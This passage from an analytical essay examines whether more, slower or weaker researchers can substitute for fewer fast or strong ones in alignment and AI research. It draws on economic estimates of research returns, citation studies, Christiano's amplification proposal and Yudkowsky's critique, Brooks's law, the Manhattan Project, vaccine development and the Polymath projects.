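This is a sensible way to test whether ideas are getting harder to find, since the answer is yes with either value, but it doesn't help much in estimating how many researchers can replace one fast researcher.

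The appendix's alternative value for λ, 0.75, has since become a common assumption. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adopts it from Bloom and colleagues and calls it conservative. At this value, 100 times the research effort makes research about 30 times faster. The paper also cites evidence from Jones and Williams that λ is above 0.5, and work by Ekerdt and Wu suggesting that about half of the apparent duplication comes from a decline in researchers' average ability as the field grows.

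An estimate of about 0.4 comes from Stockfish, a chess program that volunteers improve by proposing changes and testing them in large numbers of games. Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated the returns to labour on several kinds of software, and *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses their Stockfish figure because the program had by far the best data. Greenblatt may have had this figure in mind when he described 0.4 as about the harshest penalty he had heard of.

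*GATE* then multiplies 0.4 by 0.35 to get 0.14, because extra money doesn't buy a proportionate amount of extra research labour. Readers who compare 0.14 with other values of λ may be badly misled, since it applies to spending rather than to research labour, as 0.4 does. Doubling the labour makes progress 32 per cent faster, compared with only 10 per cent for doubling the budget.

Stockfish should be unusually well suited to parallel work, since a volunteer can test a change without waiting for anyone else's theory. A λ of 0.4 there is a bad sign for fields whose results are harder to combine. But the estimate comes from one program, which already plays chess so well that it has little left to gain. That can look like duplicated effort if the model doesn't fully allow for it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers software the most relevant proxy for AI research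 that has reasonable data, and calls Erdil and colleagues' study the most detailed so far, but treats the evidence on whether automated software research would keep accelerating as inconclusive.

Estimates from AI research itself can be above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* uses the work of Ho and Whitfill (2025), who counted how many people wrote papers in three subfields of AI and compared the totals with progress in training efficiency. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with wide margins of error. In one subfield, the 90 per cent interval runs from 0.38 to 2.7. Averaged across the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01.

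Taken literally, a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, and that 16 ordinary researchers could replace one who works 50 times as fast. This is hard to believe, because the fast researcher could do the tasks of 50 people one after another. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, which Whitfill co-wrote, excludes such values by assuming that λ is at most 1.

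*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes several flaws that could produce a figure that high. Computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from better hardware. The number of authors is also an imperfect measure of labour, since people in neighbouring fields contribute ideas too. Omitting these people doesn't bias the estimate if their number grows at the same rate as the number of authors. But if the total workforce grew twice as fast (in logarithms) as the number of authors, a true λ of 0.7 would appear as 1.4.

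### Newer estimates from AI companies

Several recent studies of AI research don't estimate λ separately. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, compares growth in AI efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. It estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, a compromise between eight months for training them and four for running them. It concludes that software probably improves faster than research effort grows, which would make r greater than 1.

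The result depends heavily on what counts as progress. In the figures that Forethought collects, image-recognition systems took 16 months to double their training efficiency, while Go-playing systems took four months. In one study, nearly half of algorithm families barely improved in efficiency on very large datasets over several decades. New abilities are even harder to measure. The changes that turned GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT made the model far more useful, but it isn't clear how much progress they represent.

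Tadepalli measures how much less computation a model needs to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions. This efficiency grows about 3.2-fold a year, but the figure comes from a few open models over a short period. He therefore combines it with three estimates of training efficiency and uses about 2.5-fold. The number of staff at leading AI laboratories has grown about 2.3- or 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. Dividing the logarithm of efficiency growth by the logarithm of staff growth gives a ratio a little above 1, close to the 1.07 he uses to judge whether an intelligence explosion is possible. Using only the science-question figure would give a ratio of about 1.35.

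*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists estimates of algorithmic progress that run from 1.5-fold a year for training small models to 10-fold a year for everything that goes into an AI system, and estimates of staff growth from two- to three-fold a year. If staff were the only research input, these figures would allow an even wider range for r, from 0.4 to 3.3. The paper also counts computing power as research effort, weighted by its share of spending. This is more realistic, but it makes the answer depend on company accounts that outsiders mostly have to estimate.

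The formula for r also assumes steady growth, whereas AI companies have been hiring and buying chips at an extraordinary rate.

Researchers could probably estimate an r for some empirical alignment research, such as reducing the number of successful jailbreaks. Conceptual alignment research has no accepted unit of progress, so researchers lack even the first of the two growth rates for it.

### What happens in a sudden surge

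Even if λ was three quarters for the economy over the past century, it might be lower for a field that grows to fifty times its size in a year.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explains why in a note that credits the point to Trammell. A few researchers can divide up the tasks that are easiest to do in parallel. As more researchers join, the remaining tasks are harder to divide, until nearly everyone is waiting for experiments that have to happen in order. The note replaces the power law with a logarithm to model this, chosen so that at today's number of researchers it behaves just like a power law with λ = 0.75. The two curves are almost identical for small increases in the number of researchers but not for large ones.

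| Growth in the number of researchers | Speed of progress under the power law | Speed of progress under the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 4 per cent | 1.03 times | 1.03 times |
| 2-fold | 1.7 times | 1.5 times |
| 10-fold | 5.6 times | 2.7 times |
| 50-fold | 19 times | 3.9 times |
| 1,000-fold | 180 times | 6.2 times |
| 10 million-fold | 180,000 times | 13 times |

These figures assume that ideas do not get harder to find. The research workforce has grown about 4 per cent a year, which is too little to measure the difference between the two curves over a single year. The curves differ more over the 20-fold growth since 1930, for which the power law predicts progress 9.5 times as fast and the logarithm only 3.2 times. But ideas also got harder to find over those decades, by an unknown amount, so the logarithm can fit the same history if difficulty rose less than the power law implies.

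*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* conservatively forecasts a ten-million-fold increase in research effort in the decade after AI matches human research. If progress scales with effort as a power law, this increase easily produces a century of progress in ten years. If progress scales logarithmically, that result is no longer clear, according to the paper, especially once ideas also get harder to find.

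*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* similarly warns that economists have checked these models only against growth of a few per cent a year.

For human alignment researchers, the middle of the table matters most, because funders might conceivably make a small field ten times as large within a few years, but not ten million times. At ten times the size, the two curves differ by only a factor of two, so the formula's failure for enormous workforces is not a reason to dismiss hiring. However, a λ estimated from slow growth doesn't justify claiming that enough people could match a fifty-fold speedup, which under the logarithm would take more than 10^28 times as many people.

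### Small teams and large fields

Growth statistics count research effort the same way whether a thousand people work alone or on one project. Citation studies can distinguish between these cases. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014 in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*.

The measure of disruption is based on what later papers cite. A study seems to have replaced the earlier work in its references if later papers cite only the study, and to have developed that work if they cite both. If 60 later papers cite only the study, 20 cite both the study and its references, and 20 cite only the references, the score is 60 minus 20, divided by 100, or 0.4. Scores range from 1, when every later paper cites only the study, to −1, when every later paper cites both.

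Papers became steadily less disruptive as teams grew. Single authors were about as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the most-cited 5 per cent, but 72 per cent more likely to write one in the most disruptive 5 per cent. Differences in topic explained only a small part of the decline, and most of it appeared when the same people moved between smaller and larger teams.

This fits Soares's impression that new concepts come from a few people who withdraw to think. But it doesn't show that a large field is worse than a small one, because a thousand researchers can work in 500 pairs. For a funder who wants new ideas, the finding is a reason to support many small teams, but it is only weak evidence about how many researchers to hire.

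In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) analysed 90 million papers in 241 subjects and the 1.8 billion citations between them. They measured a field's size by the number of papers published in it each year. In larger fields, papers that were already highly cited received a greater share of the citations, and the list of most-cited papers changed less. The correlation between one year's ranking of the top 50 papers and the next year's was about 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in a field with 100,000. Between the same two field sizes, the share of new papers with a disruption score above zero fell from about 49 per cent to 13 per cent.

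Chu and Evans suggest that when there are too many papers to study properly, readers fall back on the ones everybody already knows, and a promising new idea can't gradually gain attention. If so, reading is a serial bottleneck, because each researcher has to read papers one after another even when a hundred people write them at the same time. A field of a thousand alignment researchers might then overlook the right idea even if one of them had it.

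However, field size may not be the cause. Fields may grow large after they have settled on methods that work, because settled methods let newcomers contribute quickly. A field can also progress rapidly while its list of famous papers stays the same. For years, AI researchers have cited the paper that introduced the transformer, while the systems they build with transformers have improved greatly.

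Critics have also questioned the disruption score itself. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, point out that papers now have much longer reference lists. As a result, more later papers cite a study's references without citing the study itself, which pushes scores towards zero even if research is as original as ever. They reanalysed the relationship between disruption and team size and found that it was very small overall, with disruption rising slightly as teams grew beyond about eight authors.

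Missing data can also inflate disruption scores. If a database records no references for a paper, it cannot count later papers as citing those references, so the paper gets the highest possible score. Holst and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dataset artefacts are the hidden drivers of the declining disruptiveness in science* that such records explain much of an apparent decline in disruption over recent decades. Their argument concerns that decline, not the studies of team or field size, but those studies use the same kind of score.

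Chu and Evans's finding about famous papers doesn't depend on the disruption score, so this criticism weakens it less than it weakens Wu, Wang and Evans's finding. But it is still based on what scientists cite, which may differ from what they have learned. Neither study gives a value for λ.

### Speed, which nobody has observed

All these statistics measure the number of researchers, the money spent on them or the papers they write. Nobody has observed a field whose researchers became fifty times faster while their number stayed the same. The claim that such a field would advance fifty times as fast comes from the models' simplifying assumption that every step speeds up equally.

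The closest historical cases to faster serial research are tools such as computers, which made calculation millions of times faster. Scientists still had to choose problems, build equipment and persuade one another at the old speed. The number of scientists was also growing, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from faster calculation.

If a few researchers became much faster, the usual statistics might show more researchers instead of faster ones. Bloom and colleagues weight researchers by pay, so 20 people who worked fifty times as fast as their peers and earned fifty times as much would count as 1,000 ordinary researchers.

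With a λ of 0.4, having a tenth as many researchers would make AI progress 2.5 times slower, while having researchers who worked at a tenth of the speed would make it ten times slower. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* groups the two cases together when it says that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were "ten times fewer or slower".

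AI companies may soon produce better evidence, since AI systems already do much of their programming and a growing share of their research. The paper suggests that governments consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Such reports would improve estimates of r. To learn about serial speed, economists would also need to know how many AI researchers were working at once, how long each step took them, and which steps had to wait for the results of other steps.

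## Whether many weaker researchers add up to a strong one

If a growing field's new researchers are weaker than its current ones, what the newcomers can achieve together depends on how their contributions combine.

### Sum, maximum and threshold

Suppose a developer wants to protect an AI model from jailbreaks and can hire either one strong researcher or 100 weaker ones. The strong researcher finds ten new jailbreaks a month, and each weaker researcher finds one. If the weaker researchers all find different jailbreaks, they find 100 a month, ten times as many as the strong researcher. Output here is the *sum* of the contributions, so enough weaker researchers can outperform a strong one, however weak each is.

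The developer also wants a detector, a program that recognises jailbreaks, and will install only the one that works best. Output is now the *maximum*, or best single contribution. The strong researcher's detector catches 90 per cent of jailbreaks. The weaker researchers' detectors catch between 40 and 70 per cent, so the best the group can offer is 70 per cent, and the developer has no use for its other 99 detectors.

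Finally, the developer wants a proof that no jailbreak of a certain kind can succeed. The proof must have no gaps, and it requires mathematics that none of the 100 can master, so only the strong researcher produces one. Output here has a *threshold* of ability, so a million researchers below it would achieve no more than 100.

Which rule applies depends on how the work is organised as well as on the task. The developer could install many detectors and block any prompt that at least one of them flags. If ten detectors each catch 60 per cent of jailbreaks and their misses are independent, together they miss only about one in 10,000. But their false alarms would also add up, and detectors built by people with the same training probably miss the same prompts. Similarly, weaker mathematicians might produce the proof if someone could break it into steps that each of them can manage. People who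 disagree about whether a problem has a threshold often disagree about whether it can be divided this way.

### The best of many draws

When only the best contribution counts, the value of extra people depends on how widely people vary. If ability is normally distributed, like IQ scores, the gap between the best score among N people and the mean grows only about as fast as the square root of the logarithm of N. If contributions instead have a heavy tail, so that one ten times as large is a hundred times as rare, the best contribution grows roughly as the square root of N.

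| Number of people | Expected best score, normal distribution | Expected best contribution, heavy tail (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 123 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 138 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 149 | 28 |
| 10,000 | 158 | 89 |
| 1,000,000 | 173 | 890 |

Going from 100 people to 10,000 adds 20 points to the best score but makes the best contribution ten times as large. If the distribution of contributions has an even heavier tail, the best contribution grows in proportion to the number of people, which is similar to what one of Soares's readers found in a simulation.

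The same group of people can have normally distributed test scores and very unequal research output. For example, if each standard deviation of ability multiplies a researcher's output by 2.7, the best of 100 people typically produces about 12 times as much as the median person, and the best of a million about 130 times as much.

The shape of the distribution matters even more when the added people come from a weaker pool. In a normal population with a mean of 100, about one person in 740 scores above 145. If the mean is 85, only about one in 32,000 does, so the weaker pool must be 43 times as large to contain as many such people. With the heavy-tailed distribution in the table, a pool in which everyone's output is halved must be only four times as large to contain as many contributions above any high bar.

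A funder who could identify the best researchers in advance wouldn't need to hire the rest to find them. *Will The University Endowment Tax Slow Scientific Progress?*, a study of applicants to MIT's economics PhD programme, suggests this is partly possible. The admissions committee's rankings were a remarkably strong predictor of long-run research success and accounted for a substantial part of the gap between graduates of elite and other programmes. But the committee was judging applicants to an established discipline, with grades and references from people who knew what good work in it looked like. Conceptual alignment researchers agree much less about what good work looks like, which strengthens the case for trying more people.

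### How much weaker the added researchers are

*Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates how far the average ability of American researchers fell as the research workforce expanded. It counts people as researchers if they had a degree, worked in science, engineering or a related occupation, and gave research or development as their main activity. Between 1960 and 2017 the number of researchers rose about six-fold, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent.

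No survey measured these people's research ability, so Ekerdt and Wu inferred it from pay. If a growing occupation draws in less able people, the gap between its high and low earners should widen, and in research it did. They also compared people who changed jobs between 2010 and 2015 with those who didn't. People who left research had been earning about 8 per cent less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of a research career are weaker than the average researcher. Graduates who moved into research, by contrast, had been earning nearly 20 per cent more than those who stayed in other work.

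Ekerdt and Wu fit a model to these patterns and estimate that researchers' average ability fell by 48.9 per cent. So although the number of researchers grew sixfold, their total ability only about tripled. Almost all of the decline came from the expansion of higher education, as the share of workers with degrees rose from about 10 to 37 per cent. A smaller share of graduates went into research over time, which by itself slightly raised researchers' average ability.

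This changes the estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 1 and technology improves by 1.5 per cent a year, β is 1.72 when the fall in researchers' average ability is ignored and 0.93 when it is included. On these figures, the decline in average ability accounts for nearly half of the apparent increase in difficulty.

The correction multiplies the ratio λ/β by 1.85, but we can't tell from it how much of the increase comes from λ. Ekerdt and Wu treat duplication of effort as separate from the decline in average ability. Average ability falls when researchers become a larger *share* of the workforce, whereas duplication depends on how many researchers there are. If a country's population and its research workforce both doubled, the average researcher would be as able as before but might still duplicate more of others' work.

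The estimate of ability depends heavily on the assumption that the whole increase in pay differences among graduates came from differences in ability. If employers began to reward the same skills more unequally, ability fell by less than estimated. But the model implies that graduates' pay advantage would have been about 32 per cent higher if their average ability hadn't declined between 1960 and 2000, which is close to an independent estimate of 30 per cent.

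In a later appendix to the same work, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) put the fall at 52.6 per cent between 1960 and 2021 and add evidence not based on pay. Scientists and engineers in a survey of young Americans that began in 1997 had lower and more varied scores on a military aptitude test than those in a similar survey from 1979, while other workers' scores showed no such change. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s also got about 43 per cent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjustment for patent year. Ekerdt and Wu caution that the later inventors may have had less experience, or more to learn before they could contribute. In Denmark, the average IQ of new PhD students also fell substantially after a 2002 policy change expanded PhD enrolment.

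Recruiting from a wider population could offset some of the decline. The foreign-born share of the workforce grew between 1970 and 2021, and the baseline model gives a fall of 37.6 per cent over that period. The fall would be 31.7 per cent if differences in pay and career between immigrants and other Americans reflected only ability. Ekerdt and Wu consider that assumption extreme, since it would make immigrants 85 per cent more able as researchers on average. But alignment research now recruits from a few cities and universities, so it could probably grow considerably before it had to accept much weaker people.

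Under the sum rule, which Ekerdt and Wu's model assumes, even halving average ability is a modest problem. At a λ of 0.75, matching a fifty-fold speedup takes about 180 times as many people if they are equally able, or 360 times as many if they are half as able. Under the maximum rule, a lower average does no harm if the strong researchers are still there. Under the threshold rule, the result depends on whether anyone in the group can do the work, which can't be determined from the average alone.

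### The Ortega hypothesis

In *The Revolt of the Masses* (1930), the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset claimed that experimental science owes much of its progress to quite mediocre people, because its methods let them do useful work on small, separate problems. The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole called this the Ortega hypothesis and tested it in a 1972 article in *Science* by looking at whose work physicists cited. They found that most citations went to a small number of scientists, and concluded that physics might progress just as fast with fewer people.

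Lutz Bornmann and colleagues found a related pattern in 2010. In the life, health, physical and social sciences, highly cited papers relied more on earlier highly cited papers than less-cited papers did. But citations leave out much of what influences research, as Michael and Barbara MacRoberts argued in the 1980s. Scientists rarely cite the person who calibrated their instrument or the many people whose failed attempts persuaded them to try something else.

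Even if citations measured influence perfectly, the Coles' conclusion would also require that somebody can tell in advance which scientists to do without. In the heavy-tailed example, a field that shrank from 10,000 people to 100 at random would lose nine tenths of the value of its best contribution, but it would lose nothing if it kept the right 100. So even if a few scientists do nearly all the important work, a large field may be the only way to find them.

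### When strong researchers disappear

In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), the economists Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied the co-authors of 112 eminent academic scientists who died early and unexpectedly. After the deaths, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and didn't recover. Other people evidently couldn't fully replace these scientists, but the co-authors kept more than nine tenths of their productivity.

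*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compares the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose eminent scientists had lived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field. Researchers who had never worked with the scientist who died published over 8 per cent more, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. They also drew on different earlier research.

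The field changed direction after the star's death. It should have stagnated if only the star could have done the important work, so this is evidence against a strict threshold at the level of a single person. It also gives some support to Soares's view that established leaders can hold back new ideas, though an 8 per cent increase falls far short of showing that a field must wait a generation. But the people who moved in weren't necessarily weak. Some may have been as able as the star but unwilling to compete while the star was alive.

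Fabian Waldinger studied a much larger loss, the dismissal of Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities, which the Nazi government began in 1933. Some departments lost many people while others lost none. In a 2012 study of physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed, he found no evidence that losing colleagues made them less productive, even when the colleagues had been outstanding.

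PhD students fared worse when Nazi Germany dismissed their professors. Waldinger's 2010 study of mathematics found that raising the quality of a department's professors by one standard deviation made its PhD students 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal and 10 points more likely to become full professors. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compared the dismissals with the destruction of university buildings by wartime bombing. Losing a tenth of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, with effects that persisted for decades, while losing a tenth of its buildings reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, from which departments recovered. Losing star scientists did particular damage because they had attracted other good scientists.

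Waldinger's results suggest that strong researchers contribute more through the people they train and recruit than through their effect on colleagues' short-term output. A field that grows quickly by hiring weaker researchers may therefore need its strongest members to teach, which takes time from their own research. A field with a short deadline would have little time to benefit from that training.

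These studies examine what happens when a strong researcher leaves and everyone else stays. They can show that the researcher was hard to replace with the people already there. But none of them compares one strong researcher with a hundred weaker ones, so they can't show how many extra people would have made up for the loss.

### Amplification

Christiano has proposed a way to build capable AI systems from weaker ones. It starts with a weak system that people trust. Many copies of it work together, each handling a small piece of a larger task. Developers then train a new system to imitate the whole group, but faster. Copies of the new system form the next group, and the process repeats. Christiano uses the term *capability amplification* for the step in which many weak reasoners together do what one of them couldn't do alone. The aim is to make each system more capable than the last without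 losing the good intentions of the first.

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Yudkowsky doubts that the assembly would work. He recalls that Christiano described it as people who live for a single day and pass messages to one another, none of whom sees the whole picture. Yudkowsky calls this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules that let him answer questions in Chinese. The room appears to understand the language, but the man doesn't, so he couldn't use it to say which restaurant he likes.

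Yudkowsky then gives a test case in which each copy starts out knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra by the end of a day, and then stops running. He asks how any number of these copies, one after another, could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives to choose better steps. He picked this method because he couldn't think of an everyday comparison that would explain it well enough to use in a design. Acceleration gives people some idea of a second derivative, but not of this method. Anyone who found such a comparison would almost certainly have to understand calculus already.

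Yudkowsky thinks the group would fail or succeed in the wrong way. Its members might carry out the steps of a program they don't understand, like an immortal dog trained to operate a computer. The group would then be capable, but its members' good intentions wouldn't guide the program, because none of them could tell whether it was being used for good or ill. He had also understood that the first copies would be less able than an average person, and he isn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who each live for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel.

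Yudkowsky's doubts are about low ability and short lives, not large groups as such. He believes a civilization of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good things, despite some remaining risks. The one-day limit was practical, since developers couldn't collect enough training examples if each copy had to work for a month.

In his reply, printed alongside the challenge, Christiano agrees that a group of trustworthy members can still behave in an untrustworthy way, and that amplification can't do better than letting one person think for as long as they like. But he expects that people who each have little time would still eventually reach good enough answers to the questions that matter. He also says his argument doesn't rely on good parts automatically making a good whole. He thinks systems go wrong because of particular kinds of optimization inside them, so the task is to combine the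 copies without introducing those kinds.

He says the remaining dispute is about the "decomposability of cognitive work", and suggests testing it on simple tasks where he and Yudkowsky would predict different results. He wouldn't use Hessian-free optimization as the test, because inventing algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, but he thought other feasible tasks would look even harder to him. Researchers have since tried splitting problems among people who each work for only a few minutes.

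The reply is right that this is an empirical question, and ordinary institutions give Christiano some support. Nobody understands every part of an airliner, and engineers routinely build on calculations they couldn't have made themselves. But those engineers each spent years learning a subject. Yudkowsky's case is hard because a day isn't long enough to learn calculus, and a written summary helps only a reader who has time to understand it. If every new member has to start from arithmetic, the group can pass on its results, but perhaps not the understanding needed to extend them.

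Real alignment researchers live for more than a day, so they are in a much better position than these copies, but they could still have trouble checking their work. A thousand researchers of modest ability might use a lot of computing power to find a promising way to align an AI system and then be unable to tell whether it was sound. Adding more people with the same limits wouldn't help unless someone found a way to split up the checking too.

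### Ability is different from speed

A one-day copy that ran fifty times as fast might well learn calculus, because it would have fifty days of thinking. At ordinary speed it runs out of time, and more copies can't help if each one still has to stop after a day's learning. But other limits don't depend on time. A researcher who wouldn't think of a new concept in a hundred years at ordinary speed won't think of it in two years at fifty times that speed. In that case, neither more researchers nor faster ones can substitute for a more able one.

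This makes it risky to use the evidence about stars as evidence for serial speed. A star's record of papers and citations reflects a mix of better ideas, faster work, longer hours and more assistants. The AI researchers in Greenblatt and Lifland's thought experiment are also both faster and better than the staff of an ordinary company. If strong scientists succeed mainly because they see things that others miss, their example shows little about what an average scientist would achieve at fifty times the speed.

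A larger group can even have an advantage over a faster one when ability varies. Suppose someone recruits the 1,000 ordinary researchers and the 20 fast ones at random from a population with a mean IQ of 100, and solving the problem requires someone with an IQ above 145. The larger group has a 74 per cent chance of including such a person, compared with 3 per cent for the smaller one.

The advantage largely disappears if the recruiter can choose the 20 best of the 1,000 and speed them up, as a developer might do by copying its best AI system. It also disappears if success depends more on luck in each attempt than on who makes the attempt, as in the lottery model. If the 1,000 are all copies of one AI system, they don't have this advantage at all.

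## Projects in which many people worked on one problem

If a thousand people are to do the work of twenty fast researchers, somebody has to combine what the thousand produce. Software companies, governments, mathematicians and chess players have all put large groups on a single problem, and their experience shows how hard this can be. None of them fairly compared using more people with using faster ones. Their results varied widely, and much of the variation seems to depend on whether someone could check each contribution easily and combine it with the rest.

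### Late software

In the 1960s Fred Brooks managed the development of OS/360, an operating system for IBM's mainframe computers. When the project fell behind, he added programmers, and he later concluded that this had delayed it further. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) he stated what people now call Brooks's law: adding people to a late software project makes it later. He called this an "outrageous oversimplification".

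He gives the example of three programmers who have four months to do twelve person-months of work. The first month's work takes them two months, so nine person-months remain and the deadline is two months away. In theory, four and a half people could still finish on time, so the manager hires two more. But one of the original three has to spend a month training them, while the other two complete two person-months of work. At the start of the last month, five trained people have seven person-months of work left.

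The project will therefore miss its deadline, but on these figures alone it would finish after 4.4 months, compared with five without the new hires. Hiring makes it later only if dividing the work among five people instead of three adds more than three person-months of work. Brooks thought the extra work could be considerable, because the team has to redo some of what it has already divided up and then spend longer testing the pieces together. Everyone also has more colleagues to keep informed. Three people form three pairs, five form ten, and fifty form 1,225. In a simulation published in 1989, the management researcher Tarek Abdel-Hamid found that adding people to a late project always made it more expensive but didn't always make it later.

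Programmers can write the parts of an operating system at the same time, but they first have to agree on how the parts will fit together, and they can't test the whole until the parts exist. A programmer can test one part alone, but many faults appear only when it runs with the others, so combining the parts takes a lot of work.

For alignment, Brooks's law is mainly a reason to avoid rushed hiring. If a laboratory discovers a serious problem six months before it plans to release a system, its experts may lose more time teaching newcomers than the newcomers save. The law is a weaker objection to enlarging the field several years ahead, when there is time to train newcomers and they can start their own projects.

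Lawrence Putnam, who had managed research and development projects for the US Army, proposed a more precise rule in 1978. His equation is

size of program = C × effort^(1/3) × time^(4/3),

where C depends on the team's tools and skill. For a program of a given size, effort rises with the fourth power of schedule compression. Halving the time takes 16 times the effort, and because all that effort has to fit into half the time, it takes 32 times the people. This corresponds to a parallelization exponent of 0.2, at which a fifty-fold speedup would take more than 300 million times as many people.

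The equation gives absurd results if we take it that far. It implies that one programmer would write about three times as much in two years as in one, and that 20 people working for 50 years would write 184 times as much as 1,000 people working for one year. Putnam based it on projects with ordinary teams and deadlines, and it can't be trusted outside that range.

The evidence is mixed even within the range. In 1981 the software engineer Barry Boehm fitted a rival model, COCOMO, to 63 projects. In his model, finishing in three quarters of the normal time takes 23 per cent more effort. In a later version, fitted to 161 projects, it takes 43 per cent more, and under Putnam's rule it takes over 200 per cent more. Boehm's figures correspond to exponents of about 0.58 and 0.45, although he thought it was practically impossible to shorten a schedule by more than a quarter. Ross Jeffery, who studied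 commercial information systems in 1987, found that changes in schedule had no consistent effect on effort.

These studies also share a weakness because managers don't choose deadlines and team sizes at random. If they put more people on projects that are already in trouble, large teams will look more wasteful than they are. An exponent of 0.2 is therefore better treated as a pessimistic guess than a measurement. Boehm's view that small speedups take moderate extra effort, and that there is a limit on large ones, seems more believable and resembles Trammell's ceiling.

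### Crash programmes

Unlike Brooks, who knew what his programmers had to build, the scientists who advised the US government on an atomic bomb in 1942 didn't know which of several methods would work. A bomb needed either plutonium, which had to be made in a nuclear reactor, or uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and is chemically almost identical to the rest. The scientists were considering two kinds of reactor and three ways of separating uranium (centrifuges, porous barriers and electromagnets). Since they couldn't tell which method would be quickest and feared that Germany was ahead, they recommended pursuing all five.

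The Manhattan Project, which took over this work, dropped the centrifuge later that year and added another separation method, thermal diffusion, in 1944. None of the three remaining methods worked well enough on its own, so in 1945 the project ran them in series. The thermal diffusion plant raised the share of uranium-235 to just under 0.9 per cent, and the other two plants raised it to more than 80 per cent. Engineers could connect these rival methods because the plants all produced the same substance, enriched uranium, and they could measure how enriched it was.

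The plutonium work had a longer chain of dependent steps. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in December 1942, and a larger pilot reactor started in November 1943. The project had already begun building full-size reactors by then, to save time. But physicists couldn't test reactor-made plutonium until the spring of 1944, when they found that it would go off too early in the bomb they had designed for it. A small group at Los Alamos had been working on a different design since 1943, and the laboratory reorganised around that design in the summer. The first test followed in July 1945. Having a second design under way probably saved months, but extra physicists could not have measured the defect before a reactor had made the plutonium.

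In a 1961 article, the economist Richard Nelson explained that this kind of duplication is worth the money when the early stages of a project are cheap compared with full development and early results show which approach to choose. Suppose that each of four approaches has an even chance of passing a test that takes a year. A team that tries them in turn, stopping at the first success, has a 94 per cent chance of finding one that works within four years, and runs just under two tests on average. Four teams working side by side have the same chance after one year, but they run four tests. Working in parallel therefore saves up to three years and requires about two extra tests on average. That is worthwhile if a test costs a hundredth as much as developing the winning approach, but may not be if it costs half as much.

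The companies that developed COVID-19 vaccines worked in parallel on stages that usually follow one another. A developer normally finishes small safety trials before planning a large trial, and knows that the vaccine works before paying for mass production. In 2020 several companies combined or overlapped their trials, and governments paid for doses that they might have had to throw away. Scientists published the virus's genome in January. Pfizer and BioNTech began their large trial in late July, and the British regulator authorised their vaccine on 2 December. The fastest previous development of a new vaccine had taken about four years.

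In that trial, extra volunteers could replace only some of the waiting. The final analysis of whether the vaccine worked depended on 170 infections among about 44,000 volunteers. If infections had come at a steady rate, half as many volunteers would have needed roughly twice as long to produce the same evidence, so for this part of the trial people and time were almost perfect substitutes. But the second injection came three weeks after the first, and US regulators wanted companies to follow at least half of the volunteers for two months after that. These two waits came to nearly three months, and more volunteers couldn't have shortened them.

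Counting from January 2020 also leaves out much of the serial work. Researchers had already spent years learning how to stabilise the spike protein of related viruses and how to deliver genetic instructions to cells. The crash programme was fast partly because they had finished this part of the critical path before it began.

Funders of alignment research can copy both methods by backing rival approaches and starting later stages early. However, vaccine developers could identify the successful candidates by counting infections. Nobody has an equally good test of whether an alignment method will still work on a more capable system, so a funder with four promising approaches might not know after the first year which one to develop.

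### Polymath and the gaps between primes

Mathematicians have a reliable standard for success, since a proof is either valid or not. They have usually worked alone or in small groups, partly because it takes so long to understand someone else's argument. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that many people instead work on a problem together by posting small contributions in public. In the first of these Polymath projects, dozens of people outlined a new proof of a known theorem in six weeks, and writing it up took about six months.

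The eighth project is the most informative because its participants published their recollections, under the shared pseudonym Polymath, in *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014). Mathematicians believe, but can't prove, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, as 11 and 13 do. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, who had published little in the field for over a decade, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million. Nobody had previously proved this for any fixed limit without relying on an unproved conjecture.

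Other mathematicians soon saw that they could lower his figure, and one cut it to about 63 million by replacing a single crude estimate. Terence Tao and others then organised the effort as a Polymath project, which by June had split into five groups. Three worked on different parts of an estimate of how primes are distributed. A fourth turned that estimate into a number called k, and the fifth turned k into a bound on the gap. When one group improved its part, the next could use the result at once. After three months the bound was 4,680.

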